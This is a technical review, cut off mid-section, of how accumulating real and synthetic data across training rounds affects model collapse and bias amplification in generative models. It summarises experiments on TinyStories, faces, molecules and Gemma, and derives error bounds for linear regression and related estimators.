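# Accumulating real and synthetic data across training rounds: effects on bias and output quality

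## What accumulation means, and what it is meant to prevent

Accumulation is a way of assembling training data for generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text or images. Each new version of the model trains on the original human-made data plus all the output of every earlier version. Researchers study accumulation as a defence against the damage that builds up when models learn from model output. That damage includes both lost quality and bias, meaning a lean towards one group or viewpoint that can grow from version to version. A remedy for lost quality may do little for bias. Most of the experiments cover three to ten versions of small or mid-sized models, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest commercial systems.

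### The training loop

In round 0, a developer trains a model on real data, meaning data that people made or measured in the world. The model then generates synthetic data, the developer trains the next model on a dataset that includes this synthetic data, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle of training and generating is a round, which many papers call a generation.

Some developers run this loop on purpose. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, describe companies that collect their customers' prompts and their model's answers, then fine-tune the next version on them. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.) One motive is cost, since clean human text is getting harder to find. Companies can also lose the original data for legal reasons, when a licence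 expires or users ask them to delete their data, and the model's own output may then be most of what is left.

Other developers train on model-written text without choosing to. Language models learn largely from text crawled from the public web, and models now write a good part of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl web archive and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

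Such figures depend on which pages one counts. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those that appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They reported the raw results of a single detector, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors.

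The machine-written pages have their own bias. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. Their average score for positive sentiment was also about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34), so crawling these pages adds more positive text to a dataset.

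On the web, many models write the pages. Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether the damage seen when a model trains on its own output also occurs when it trains on text from many models. The experiments mostly test the single-model case, which is closer to a company training its model on its customer logs.

### What goes into the training pool

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 real items, and each round's model generates 1,000 synthetic ones.

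Under replacement, the round 1 model trains on 1,000 items from the round 0 model, the round 2 model trains on 1,000 items from the round 1 model, and the real data are never used again. Preservation adds a fixed share of the real data to each new synthetic batch. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a random 10%, which here would be 100 real items added to 1,000 synthetic ones.

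Accumulation keeps the lot. The pool holds 2,000 items in round 1, 3,000 in round 2 and 1,000(t + 1) in round t. The real share is therefore

1,000 / [1,000(t + 1)] = 1/(t + 1),

which is a half in round 1, a quarter in round 3 and about 9% in round 10. The share keeps falling towards zero, while the number of real items stays at 1,000 for good.

| Scheme | Pool in round 1 | Pool in round 10 | Real share in round 10 | Items processed, rounds 0 to 10 |
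|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 11,000 |
| Preservation (10%) | 1,100 | 1,100 | 9.1% | 12,000 |
| Accumulation | 2,000 | 11,000 | 9.1% | 66,000 |

By round 10, preservation and accumulation have the same share of real data, but accumulation includes all 1,000 real items and preservation only a random 100. The synthetic items in the accumulated pool also come mostly from early models, which are fewer training rounds removed from the real data.

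The last column assumes one pass over the pool in each round. Round t then takes t + 1 times as much compute as round 0, and all the rounds up to t together take (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 times as much. Wang, Wu and colleagues name this added compute as a limitation of the method. It also complicates comparisons between accumulation and replacement. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two on text, molecules and images in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and they note that their models took more training steps when data accumulated than when it was replaced. Unless experimenters control for this, a better result might come from the extra training rather than the data.

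Whether accumulation is a remedy depends on the setting. On the web, it happens without anyone choosing it, as new pages join old ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) to 15 trillion over three versions, presumably with human and machine text accumulating together. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that deleting all past data each round, as many experiments do, is unrealistic. That seems right for web-scale training, but it is less convincing for a company that fine-tunes on its own logs after a licence has run out, because the company cannot accumulate real data it is no longer allowed to use.

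### Where each round starts

The developer also has to choose which weights (the model's adjustable numbers) each round starts from. Retraining starts each round from the same base model or from random weights, while incremental fine-tuning continues from the previous round's model. Wang, Cai and colleagues consider incremental fine-tuning more practical when computing power is limited or the old data are unavailable, since the weights preserve knowledge that starting over would lose.

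The choice of starting point is independent of the choice of data. Three data schemes and two starting points give six designs, and a result from one may not hold for another. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) varied only the starting point. They discarded old synthetic data in every run and compared restarting from a fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with continuing from the latest one. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested replacement and accumulation with both starting points. Gerstgrasser and colleagues always started from new random weights.

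A study can be hard to place in the grid. Wang, Wu and colleagues write that they used each synthetic dataset "to further fine-tune the model", which reads like incremental fine-tuning, but Wang, Cai and colleagues cite the same work as an example of retraining.

The effect of accumulation depends on which weights each round starts from. A retrained model has trained only on the current pool, apart from whatever its base model learned before round 0. An incrementally fine-tuned model has also trained on every earlier pool, each of which contains the same 1,000 real items. Over rounds 0 to t, real items make up 2/(t + 2) of everything it has processed. By round 10 that is a sixth, compared with an eleventh for the retrained model. The larger share of real data may help, but any bias from earlier rounds also stays in the weights when the next round begins, and these proportions alone don't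 show which effect is larger.

### Model collapse and bias amplification

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the term "model collapse" to a wide readership with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They describe two stages of collapse. Early on, models lose the rare cases in the tails of the data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. They argue that the main cause is finite samples, with smaller contributions from models that cannot represent the data exactly and from imperfect training procedures.

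Sampling can lose rare data even when a model reproduces every frequency perfectly. Suppose that one of the 1,000 real items in the small example is in a rare dialect. The chance that a batch of 1,000 synthetic items contains no items in that dialect is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If that batch replaced the real data, no later model could learn the dialect from its training pool. Accumulation keeps the original item in every pool, which is the main argument for it.

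Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. In each later round, they started again from a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the previous round's output. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The model trained on real text scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when no real data was kept, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was kept in each round.

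Researchers disagree about how much worse a model must get to count as collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any increase in error to an unbounded one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, so accumulation can avoid collapse by their definition and still leave a model worse than one trained on real data. Much of the dispute over whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it comes from these different definitions.

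Bias amplification, which is distinct from collapse, is the growth over rounds of a measured lean or group disparity beyond its level in the starting model or data. A model could write fluent and varied news while the share of right-leaning articles climbs from 50% to 70%, and another could decay into gibberish with no political slant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, report that bias kept growing even where they had mitigated collapse. In simulations, they also produced bias amplification without sampling error, the main cause of collapse. Proskurina and colleagues saw the gap between a model's results for men and for women widen before the usual measures of quality had fallen much. The two problems overlap in the tails of the data, because a minority group's speech or experience is often rare, and a model that loses rare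 cases may lose that group with them.

Bias itself comes in two forms here, and they can move in opposite directions.

Preference bias is how far the output favours one group, viewpoint or style. Wang, Cai and colleagues measure it by giving a model the openings of 1,000 news articles, half from left-leaning and half from right-leaning outlets, and calculating the share of its continuations that a classifier labels right-leaning. An unbiased model would score about 0.5. With three labels (left, centre and right) and equal numbers of each in the input, the neutral score would be a third.

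Disparate bias is a difference in how well the model performs on two groups of inputs. In the same authors' mathematics test, the groups are easy problems from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads, and the bias is the gap in accuracy between them. The neutral level is a gap of zero, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model, so the score means little without the two accuracies. If accuracy fell from 80% to 50% on the easy problems and from 40% to 25% on the hard ones (invented figures), the gap would narrow from 40 points to 25 even though the model got worse on both groups.

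### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that accumulation "reduces bias" can describe at least four different results. One news experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues gives numbers to hang them on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, incrementally for three rounds under replacement. The right-lean score started at 0.559 and ended at 0.714. They also ran a real-data baseline, the same sequence of rounds with real articles in place of synthetic ones, and that ended at 0.598. Against these figures, a remedy could achieve any of the following after three rounds:

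1. Bias grows more slowly. A final score of 0.65 would qualify: better than 0.714, and still well above where the model began.
2. Bias holds at its starting level, here 0.559.
3. Bias matches the real-data baseline, here 0.598. Synthetic data then add nothing to the lean that real data would have produced anyway.
4. Bias returns to the neutral level, 0.5.

These results have no fixed order of strength. In this experiment, matching the baseline is a weaker result than staying at the starting level, because the baseline itself rose. The experimenters cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over the three rounds to imitate users gradually leaving. With real data that became more balanced over time, matching the baseline could be the stronger result.

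The return to neutral is a somewhat separate matter. Accumulation keeps the original data in the pool, so it can keep a model near what it learns from those data. The procedure does not move the model towards 0.5 unless the data happen to be balanced, and even balanced data may not undo a lean the base model already had. Wang, Wu and colleagues concede part of this, warning that accumulation and preservation may fail if the original dataset is biased.

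Papers on the subject tend to use "mitigate" for several of these outcomes. In their 2024 preprint, Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote that accumulation mitigated political bias in GPT-2 and even reduced it. Wang, Cai and colleagues wrote that accumulation helps mitigate the growth of preference bias. On their news task, they meant that the score rose more slowly but stayed above its starting level, the real-data baseline and 0.5.

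## Language models pretrained on their own stories

Accumulation began as an answer to lost quality. By early 2024 several groups had shown that models decay under replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what would happen if nobody threw anything away. Two earlier papers had tried something similar in part of their experiments, but Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues with first setting out the procedure explicitly. (They are not neutral judges, since both of them were among that paper's authors.)

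Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe their scheme as pessimistic because it adds large amounts of unfiltered model output to the training pool and no new human data after the start.

### Four rounds of TinyStories

The main experiment used TinyStories, a dataset of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data are, strictly speaking, synthetic. They stand in for real data because none of the models trained in the experiment produced them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from TinyStories, so researchers can pretrain many of them from random weights with relatively little compute.

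In round 0, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model on one pass through TinyStories. The model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The team either replaced the existing training data with this dataset or combined the two, then trained the next model from random weights. They ran this process with a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 and with Llama 2 models of 12, 42 and 125 million parameters.

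They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At 1.0 the model picks each token with the probability it has learned, while at 0.3 it strongly favours the most likely tokens.

The score is cross-entropy loss on stories outside the training set. It falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, which is the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

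| Model and setting | Round 0 | Accumulation, round 3 | Replacement, round 3 | Replacement, round 9 | Size-matched synthetic, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 9M, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 | – |
| GPT-2 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 9M, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
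| Llama 2 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

In all seven settings, loss rose under replacement and fell under accumulation. For the first GPT-2 model, perplexity rose from about 6 to 11 after three rounds of replacement and to 18 after nine. Larger size did little to prevent this, as the 125-million-parameter model degraded nearly as much as the smallest one.

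The decay under replacement is easy to see in the generated text. After seven rounds, the largest model wrote about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, it wrote a sensible story in round 2 about a crab that finds a smooth shell.

The most extreme results came from sampling at temperature 0.3, where nine rounds of replacement raised the loss to 9.85. Random guessing would have scored 10.8 if the model used GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict the original stories. Each round of sampling at this temperature exaggerates how often common phrasings occur, and the next model learns the exaggerated frequencies. Accumulation held the loss at 1.75 at the same temperature, but the table covers only three rounds of it.

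### Controlling for the size of the pool

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third scheme to check whether the larger pool and extra training alone explained the benefit. They still discarded all the old data in each round, but used the latest model to generate enough stories to match the size of the accumulated pool, which was twice the original amount in round 1, three times in round 2 and four times in round 3.

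With the pool size matched to accumulation, loss under replacement still rose, but more slowly. In round 3 it reached 2.18, compared with 2.39 under plain replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. With a fifth of the stories, the three figures were 2.91, 3.21 and 2.28. In both cases, matching the size closed only about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, so most of the benefit comes from the pool's contents rather than its size.

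The size-matched control doesn't show which part of the accumulated pool causes the difference in results. In round 3, a quarter of the accumulated pool is original stories and another half comes from the models of rounds 0 and 1, whereas the size-matched pool comes entirely from the round 2 model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report no run in which they kept all the old synthetic stories but dropped the originals.

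It is also odd that accumulation made the models better than they were in round 0. This is probably because one pass through the stories left those first models undertrained. The runs with a fifth of the stories support this explanation. One pass gave a loss of 2.56, and three passes over the same originals lowered it to 1.99. One pass over the accumulated pool in round 3 took a third more steps than those three passes but only reached 2.28. A developer with that much computing power would have done better to train again on the original stories. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories, though it suggests that those stories did little harm.

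Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied how long the round 0 model trained, to test whether a poor first batch of synthetic stories caused the later decay, but training length made no meaningful difference. They did not run a real-data baseline, so the experiment does not show how much better the later models could have been.

### Molecules and faces

The same team repeated the comparison on two other kinds of data, starting with molecules. They used GeoDiff, which generates three-dimensional shapes for a given molecule. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to turn random noise into data in small steps. The team trained eight GeoDiff models in sequence, beginning with 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Under replacement, the loss jumped in the first synthetic round and then barely changed, while under accumulation it stayed roughly level throughout.

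The second was faces, where accumulation did less well. The team used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code, rebuild the image from it, and can generate a new image from a random code. They trained the models on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face images, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. In each round, the model made 100 passes over the pool and then generated 163,000 new faces.

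With replacement, the generated faces all ended up looking much the same. Accumulation slowed the damage, but test loss kept rising from round to round. The faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but minor features such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

Yet the model trained on accumulated data could still accurately reconstruct glasses and hats when given test photographs of people wearing them. The researchers suspect that these details had come to occupy only a small region of the space of codes, so randomly chosen codes seldom produced them.

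This is the part of the paper most relevant to bias. A model may still be able to draw something but almost never draw it unprompted, and a score based largely on rebuilding test photographs won't reflect most of that change. A small group of people could become rare in a model's output in the same way.

Accumulation may also fail in some settings. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image experiment by another group, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they note that quality seemed to fall only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held.

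### Why the error stays bounded in linear regression

To understand these results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed a model simple enough to solve exactly. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) had already used it in *Model Collapse Demystified* to calculate the damage from replacing the data each round.

The task is to predict a number from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The list of true weights is w*. Each real label is the weighted sum under w* plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The developer has N examples and fits the weights by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. The fitted model then relabels the same N inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and these new labels are the synthetic data for the next round.

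Noise in the labels throws the fitted weights off a little. Let e₀ be the error that the noise in the real data causes, e₁ the error from the noise in the first synthetic dataset, and so on. Each of these is zero on average. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average squared size of each one is

v = σ²d / (N − d − 1).

v increases with more noise or more weights to estimate, and decreases with more examples. It is also the squared error that the misfit adds to predictions on new examples, beyond the error from unpredictable noise.

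**Replacement.** The round 0 model has weights w₀ = w* + e₀. Its labels contain e₀ as if it were part of the truth, so the round 1 model inherits that error and adds its own:

w₁ = w₀ + e₁ = w* + e₀ + e₁.

After round t the weights are w* + e₀ + e₁ + … + e_t, so the expected squared error is the average of (e₀ + e₁ + … + e_t)². The cross terms, such as e₀ times e₁, average to zero because the errors are independent and have mean zero. The remaining t + 1 squared terms each average v, so the expected squared error is (t + 1)v, which grows linearly with the number of rounds.

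**Size-matched synthetic data.** Now the round t model trains on (t + 1)N synthetic examples, all from the latest model. With t + 1 times as many examples, the squared size of the new error falls to v/(t + 1). The old errors still pass on in full, so the total is

v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1)).

This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of rounds. It is slow, but it has no ceiling.

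**Accumulation.** The pool in round t holds t + 1 datasets of equal size with the same inputs. A least-squares fit to the whole pool is then the average of the fits to the separate datasets. The first t of those fits average to w_(t−1), because that is how the previous model got its weights. The previous model also produced the newest dataset, and a fit to that dataset alone would give w_(t−1) + e_t. Averaging over all t + 1 datasets gives

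w_t = [t × w_(t−1) + (w_(t−1) + e_t)] / (t + 1) = w_(t−1) + e_t/(t + 1).

So the new error enters with a weight of only 1/(t + 1), its dataset's share of the pool. Adding up the rounds,

w_t = w* + e₀ + e₁/2 + e₂/3 + … + e_t/(t + 1).

Squaring turns each weight of 1/i into 1/i², and the cross terms vanish as before. The expected squared error is therefore

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(t + 1)²).

The infinite sum of these terms is π²/6, or about 1.645. The error therefore never exceeds 1.645 times its value in round 0, however many rounds follow.

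Suppose there are d = 20 inputs, N = 121 examples per round and noise with variance σ² = 100. Then v = 100 × 20/(121 − 20 − 1) = 20, and the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Round | Replacement | Size-matched synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| 9 | 200 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| 99 | 2,000 | 103.7 | 32.7 |
| Limit | none | none | 32.9 |

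Under accumulation, over half of the damage occurs by round 3. The factor of 1.645 applies only to the avoidable part of the error, so the total error grows by a smaller factor. Including the noise of 100 that no model can predict, the total rises from 120 to at most 132.9.

The real data's own error, e₀, stays in the weights at full strength. A growing pool doesn't average it away because every synthetic label also contains e₀. In this model, accumulation dilutes only the new errors.

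The algebra also suggests an answer to the question that the size-matched control left open. If a developer discards the real data after round 0 but keeps every synthetic dataset, the round 0 weights serve as the true weights for all later rounds, and the error stays below v(1 + π²/6), about 2.6 times its starting value. So in this simple setting, keeping the old synthetic data is enough to bound the error, and keeping the real data as well tightens the bound.

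The three schemes rank in the same order here as in the GPT-2 experiment, but the theory predicts that models get slightly worse under accumulation, whereas the language models improved. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that accumulation alone cannot improve a model from round to round. Extra training steps can help an undertrained language model but not least squares, which already finds the best fit to its data in every round. This difference is consistent with the explanation above.

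Whether this bounded rise in error counts as collapse depends on how collapse is defined, and Schaeffer and colleagues use this curve as an example of the disagreement over the definition.

### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the true relationship is linear, that there are more examples than weights, and that every fit is exact. It also assumes that each round adds the same number of examples and that the noise variance stays constant.

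The most important condition is that estimation is unbiased, meaning that the errors e₀, e₁, … average to zero, which makes the cross terms vanish. A systematic shift in the same direction in every round would add up instead of averaging out, so the π²/6 bound would no longer hold.

The requirement for more examples than weights is far from how people build large neural networks. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) gives a case with more weights than examples where the error diverges even though each fit combines real and synthetic labels.

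*Context Collapse* (2026) proves that under replacement, the error in linear regression diverges with probability one, so the high averages above are not caused by a few unlucky runs.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that training on purely synthetic data can also keep the error bounded if the datasets grow faster than in proportion to the round number. For estimates of a simple average, doubling the dataset every round keeps the error below twice its starting value. By round 10, this requires 1,024 times the original amount of data, compared with 11 times for accumulation. They also find that the datasets must grow even faster when the estimates are substantially biased.

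### Beyond linear regression

After critics asked whether the π²/6 bound applied only to linear regression, Dey and Donoho proved that it holds for large samples across the exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. Their result also covers logistic regression, which predicts categories and closely resembles the final layer of many neural networks.

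Dey and Donoho start from the fact that a model fitted to a large sample lies very close to the truth, so its synthetic data are almost indistinguishable from real data, apart from a small shift that carries the model's error into the next round. They calculated the effect of that shift using a theorem of the statistician Lucien Le Cam. In the limit of large samples, every model in the class follows the pattern derived above, in which each round keeps the previous error and adds new noise, scaled down by the number of datasets in the pool. Under replacement, the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while under accumulation it stays below π²/6 times its first value. The same ratios apply to the avoidable part of cross-entropy loss, the measure used for language models.

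Accumulation keeps at least 6/π², or about 61%, of the statistical efficiency of the real data. A developer who starts with 1,000 real items and repeats the training loop indefinitely ends up with a model roughly as accurate as one trained once on 608 of them.

The theorem also covers variety in the output. If a model has to estimate how spread out the data are, replacement drives that estimate to zero, so the output becomes more and more uniform. Under accumulation, the estimate stays above zero. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) show that for normally distributed data, the variance estimated under accumulation falls short of the true variance by a fraction of at most 2/N on average, where N is the initial number of real examples. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.2%. The usual variance estimate is slightly biased, so a small bias need not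 ruin the result. They also prove that the estimates converge to the truth only if enough fresh real data keep arriving, and otherwise settle near it.

Dey and Donoho's proof assumes that the inputs come from a known distribution that never changes, that the models belong to the right family, and that the number of rounds is fixed while the sample grows. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, object that the result has little bearing on what happens as the real share shrinks towards zero. They proved that the error can stay small even then, if the models change smoothly with their parameters and the sample in each round is not too small. They also constructed artificial models that don't meet such conditions and have a fixed chance of collapsing in round 1, when half the pool is still real.

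Dey and Donoho tested their result on four small data tables, including passenger records from the Titanic and measurements from breast cancer patients. When they fitted logistic regression 50 times in a row, loss climbed under replacement but hardly moved under accumulation. They then trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 image set, using features from four pretrained networks. Loss rose under both schemes, but more slowly under accumulation. These classifiers had too many inputs for an exact fit, so the researchers stopped training early, which means the proof does not cover this experiment.

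### What test loss leaves out

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured test loss but did not measure social or political bias in any of the three experiments. If most of the heroes in TinyStories were boys, a model that matched the dataset perfectly would write mostly about boys and still score very well on test loss.

Test loss is also an average over every token in every story. A modest change in who the stories are about could leave it almost unchanged, since most tokens would be as easy to predict as before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list the amplification of artefacts from earlier models as a separate phenomenon from the unbounded error they studied, and leave it to future work.

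## Tests with capped data pools, small samples and skewed sampling

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model on the whole accumulated pool and added each model's output to it unfiltered. Many developers could not afford to train on the whole pool and would not want to add unfiltered output. Other researchers have changed these conditions, run more rounds, or measured variety instead of test loss. Their results depend largely on whether the errors in successive rounds are random or all in the same direction.

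### "Prevents" or "delays"

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on a set of face photographs. In each round they added synthetic faces to a growing pool, then trained a new model from scratch on that pool and all the original photographs. They mainly measured Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as generated images become statistically less like real ones. Over about six rounds, FID rose and the faces became less realistic and less varied, though more slowly than with synthetic faces alone. They concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation".

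Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues say that a training loop has "gone MAD" if the expected distance between the model's output and real data grows over the rounds by any amount. The linear regression example meets that definition because its error under accumulation never stops rising. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count the same result as a success because the error stays below a fixed limit.

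Six rounds of rising FID can't show whether a ceiling exists, so they don't support the word "inevitable". In the regression example, about a quarter of the eventual growth in error comes after round 5, so a bounded curve would also still be rising at that point.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) ran a longer test in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, training 50 language models in sequence, each from scratch and with 10.6 million parameters. The real data were 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". A program can check whether an expression is well formed and true, which is much harder for prose. The researchers measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one generated expression into another.

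| Training data | Loss of diversity by the 50th model |
|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 100% (by the 39th model) |
| Fixed-size set, 10% new synthetic data each round | 68% |
| Fixed-size set, equal shares from the real data and each earlier round | 30% |
| Growing pool, no fresh real data | about 36% |
| Growing pool, 10% of each addition real | 22% |
| Growing pool, 25% of each addition real | about 11% |

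Accumulation, in the fourth row, lost over a third of the original diversity, yet the models became more accurate as they became less varied. In every scheme the team checked for correctness, the share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first synthetic batch and then rose.

Briesch and colleagues expect diversity to reach zero eventually under every scheme, but they did not observe this under accumulation. If diversity followed the regression pattern, it would level off after a loss of around 37%, with about 97% of that loss occurring by the 50th model. Each row also comes from a single run.

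Using replacement, they also started five sequences of ten rounds from equal numbers of true and false expressions. One sequence quickly moved to only true expressions and another to only false ones. A third drifted slowly towards true, and two stayed balanced. So a balanced starting dataset doesn't guarantee balanced output.

### Bell curves, kernel densities and Gemma

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested accumulation in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had found that models collapsed when new data replaced old. Several members of the Kazdan and Schaeffer group had also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so this is not an independent check. The group uses "collapse" to mean that a model deteriorates until it is useless, a stricter definition than Alemohammad's.

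In the first setting, each model fits a normal distribution to its data and then draws n new items from it. Suppose that the model estimates the variance by dividing by the number of items. Under replacement, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so it shrinks to zero. Under accumulation, the newest dataset is only one of t + 1 in the pool, and the factor in round t is

1 − 1/[n(t + 1)²].

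These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays above zero. For a single variable, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times the true variance. The expected squared error of the mean, as a share of the true variance, settles at 1 minus this number.

| Items per round | Variance kept in the limit | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
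| 10 | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

When data accumulate, even ten items per round are enough to preserve most of the variance permanently. The total loss is 16%, of which 10 percentage points come from the first fit to the real data. If each round's data replaced the earlier data instead, only 35% of the variance would remain after ten fits with ten items each.

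These figures are averages over many possible runs, and averages can mislead. Xu and colleagues ran 10,000 sequences in which they repeatedly estimated a variance from 100 items, replacing the data each round and starting from a true value of 1. After 500 rounds, over 70% of the sequences had a variance of 0.05 or less, but the largest estimate exceeded 10,000, and rare estimates that large made the average error enormous. Because a developer trains only one sequence of models, Xu and colleagues define collapse by the probability that a model ends up far from the truth, rather than by its average error.

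The second setting, kernel density estimation, exposed a weakness in accumulation. This method places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps to get a distribution. To generate a new item, the model picks a stored item at random and adds a little noise. In simulations of 100 rounds on four toy datasets, test loss rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly level under accumulation. But Kazdan and colleagues proved that if the bumps' width is fixed, the loss eventually grows without limit under both schemes.

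This happens because the noise always widens the distribution. Let h² be the variance of the noise. Replacement adds h² in every round, while accumulation adds h²/(t + 1) in round t. By round 99, replacement has added 100h² and accumulation only 5.2h². Accumulation's total still grows without limit, so it slows this error without stopping it. Kazdan and colleagues proved that the variance stays finite if the bumps narrow as the pool grows, with their width proportional to the pool's size to the power −1/5.

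The third setting used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a set of instructions and answers called HelpSteer2. Each round added about 12,500 examples. Over ten rounds, the models collapsed when new data replaced the old data, but not when the data accumulated. The largest model is far bigger than those in most studies of repeated training.

### The cost of a fixed training budget

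Full accumulation needs more computing power every round. To limit this, Kazdan and colleagues tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tested this in the same three settings, and also on linear regression and TinyStories. In all five, test loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

They show this added error as curves, without figures, but it can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose each model estimates an average, the samples are large and the spread of the data is known. Let v be the expected squared error of the round 0 model. The average of a random sample from the pool differs slightly from the pool's average, and this extra error carries over into the model's synthetic data. The expected errors, in multiples of v, are as follows.

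| Round | Replacement | Accumulation, fixed-size sample | Accumulation, whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 99 | 100 | 2.90 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | 2.93 | 1.64 |

The cap makes the final error about 1.8 times as large, but the error remains bounded. In return, no round of training takes more compute than the first.

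Briesch and colleagues' third scheme, which takes equal shares of data from every round, also caps the accumulated data. It lost 30% of its diversity, compared with 36% for the growing pool, so the cap did no visible harm in this test. However, they trained every model for at most 5,000 steps, so training was limited even with the growing pool.

The cap is a more serious problem for rare data. The real items stay in storage, but each has only a 1/(t + 1) chance of entering the training sample in round t. In round 9, a single real item in a rare dialect would have a 90% chance of being left out.

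A cap reduces both the number of real items in training and their share, whereas full accumulation reduces only their share. Kazdan and colleagues tested which matters more by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples, in a single round. Taken separately, the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share explained 34%.

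In the same study, adding about 1,024 synthetic examples slightly improved the model when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and purely real datasets beat mixed ones with ten times as many real examples. A developer with thousands of good real examples may therefore do better to leave out synthetic data, even if accumulating it alongside the real data would not cause a collapse.

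### When repeated fitting stays accurate

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem on a shrinking share of real data also specifies how much data each round needs. In their setting, each model is fit to the whole pool by maximum likelihood, so its parameters are those that make the pooled data most probable.

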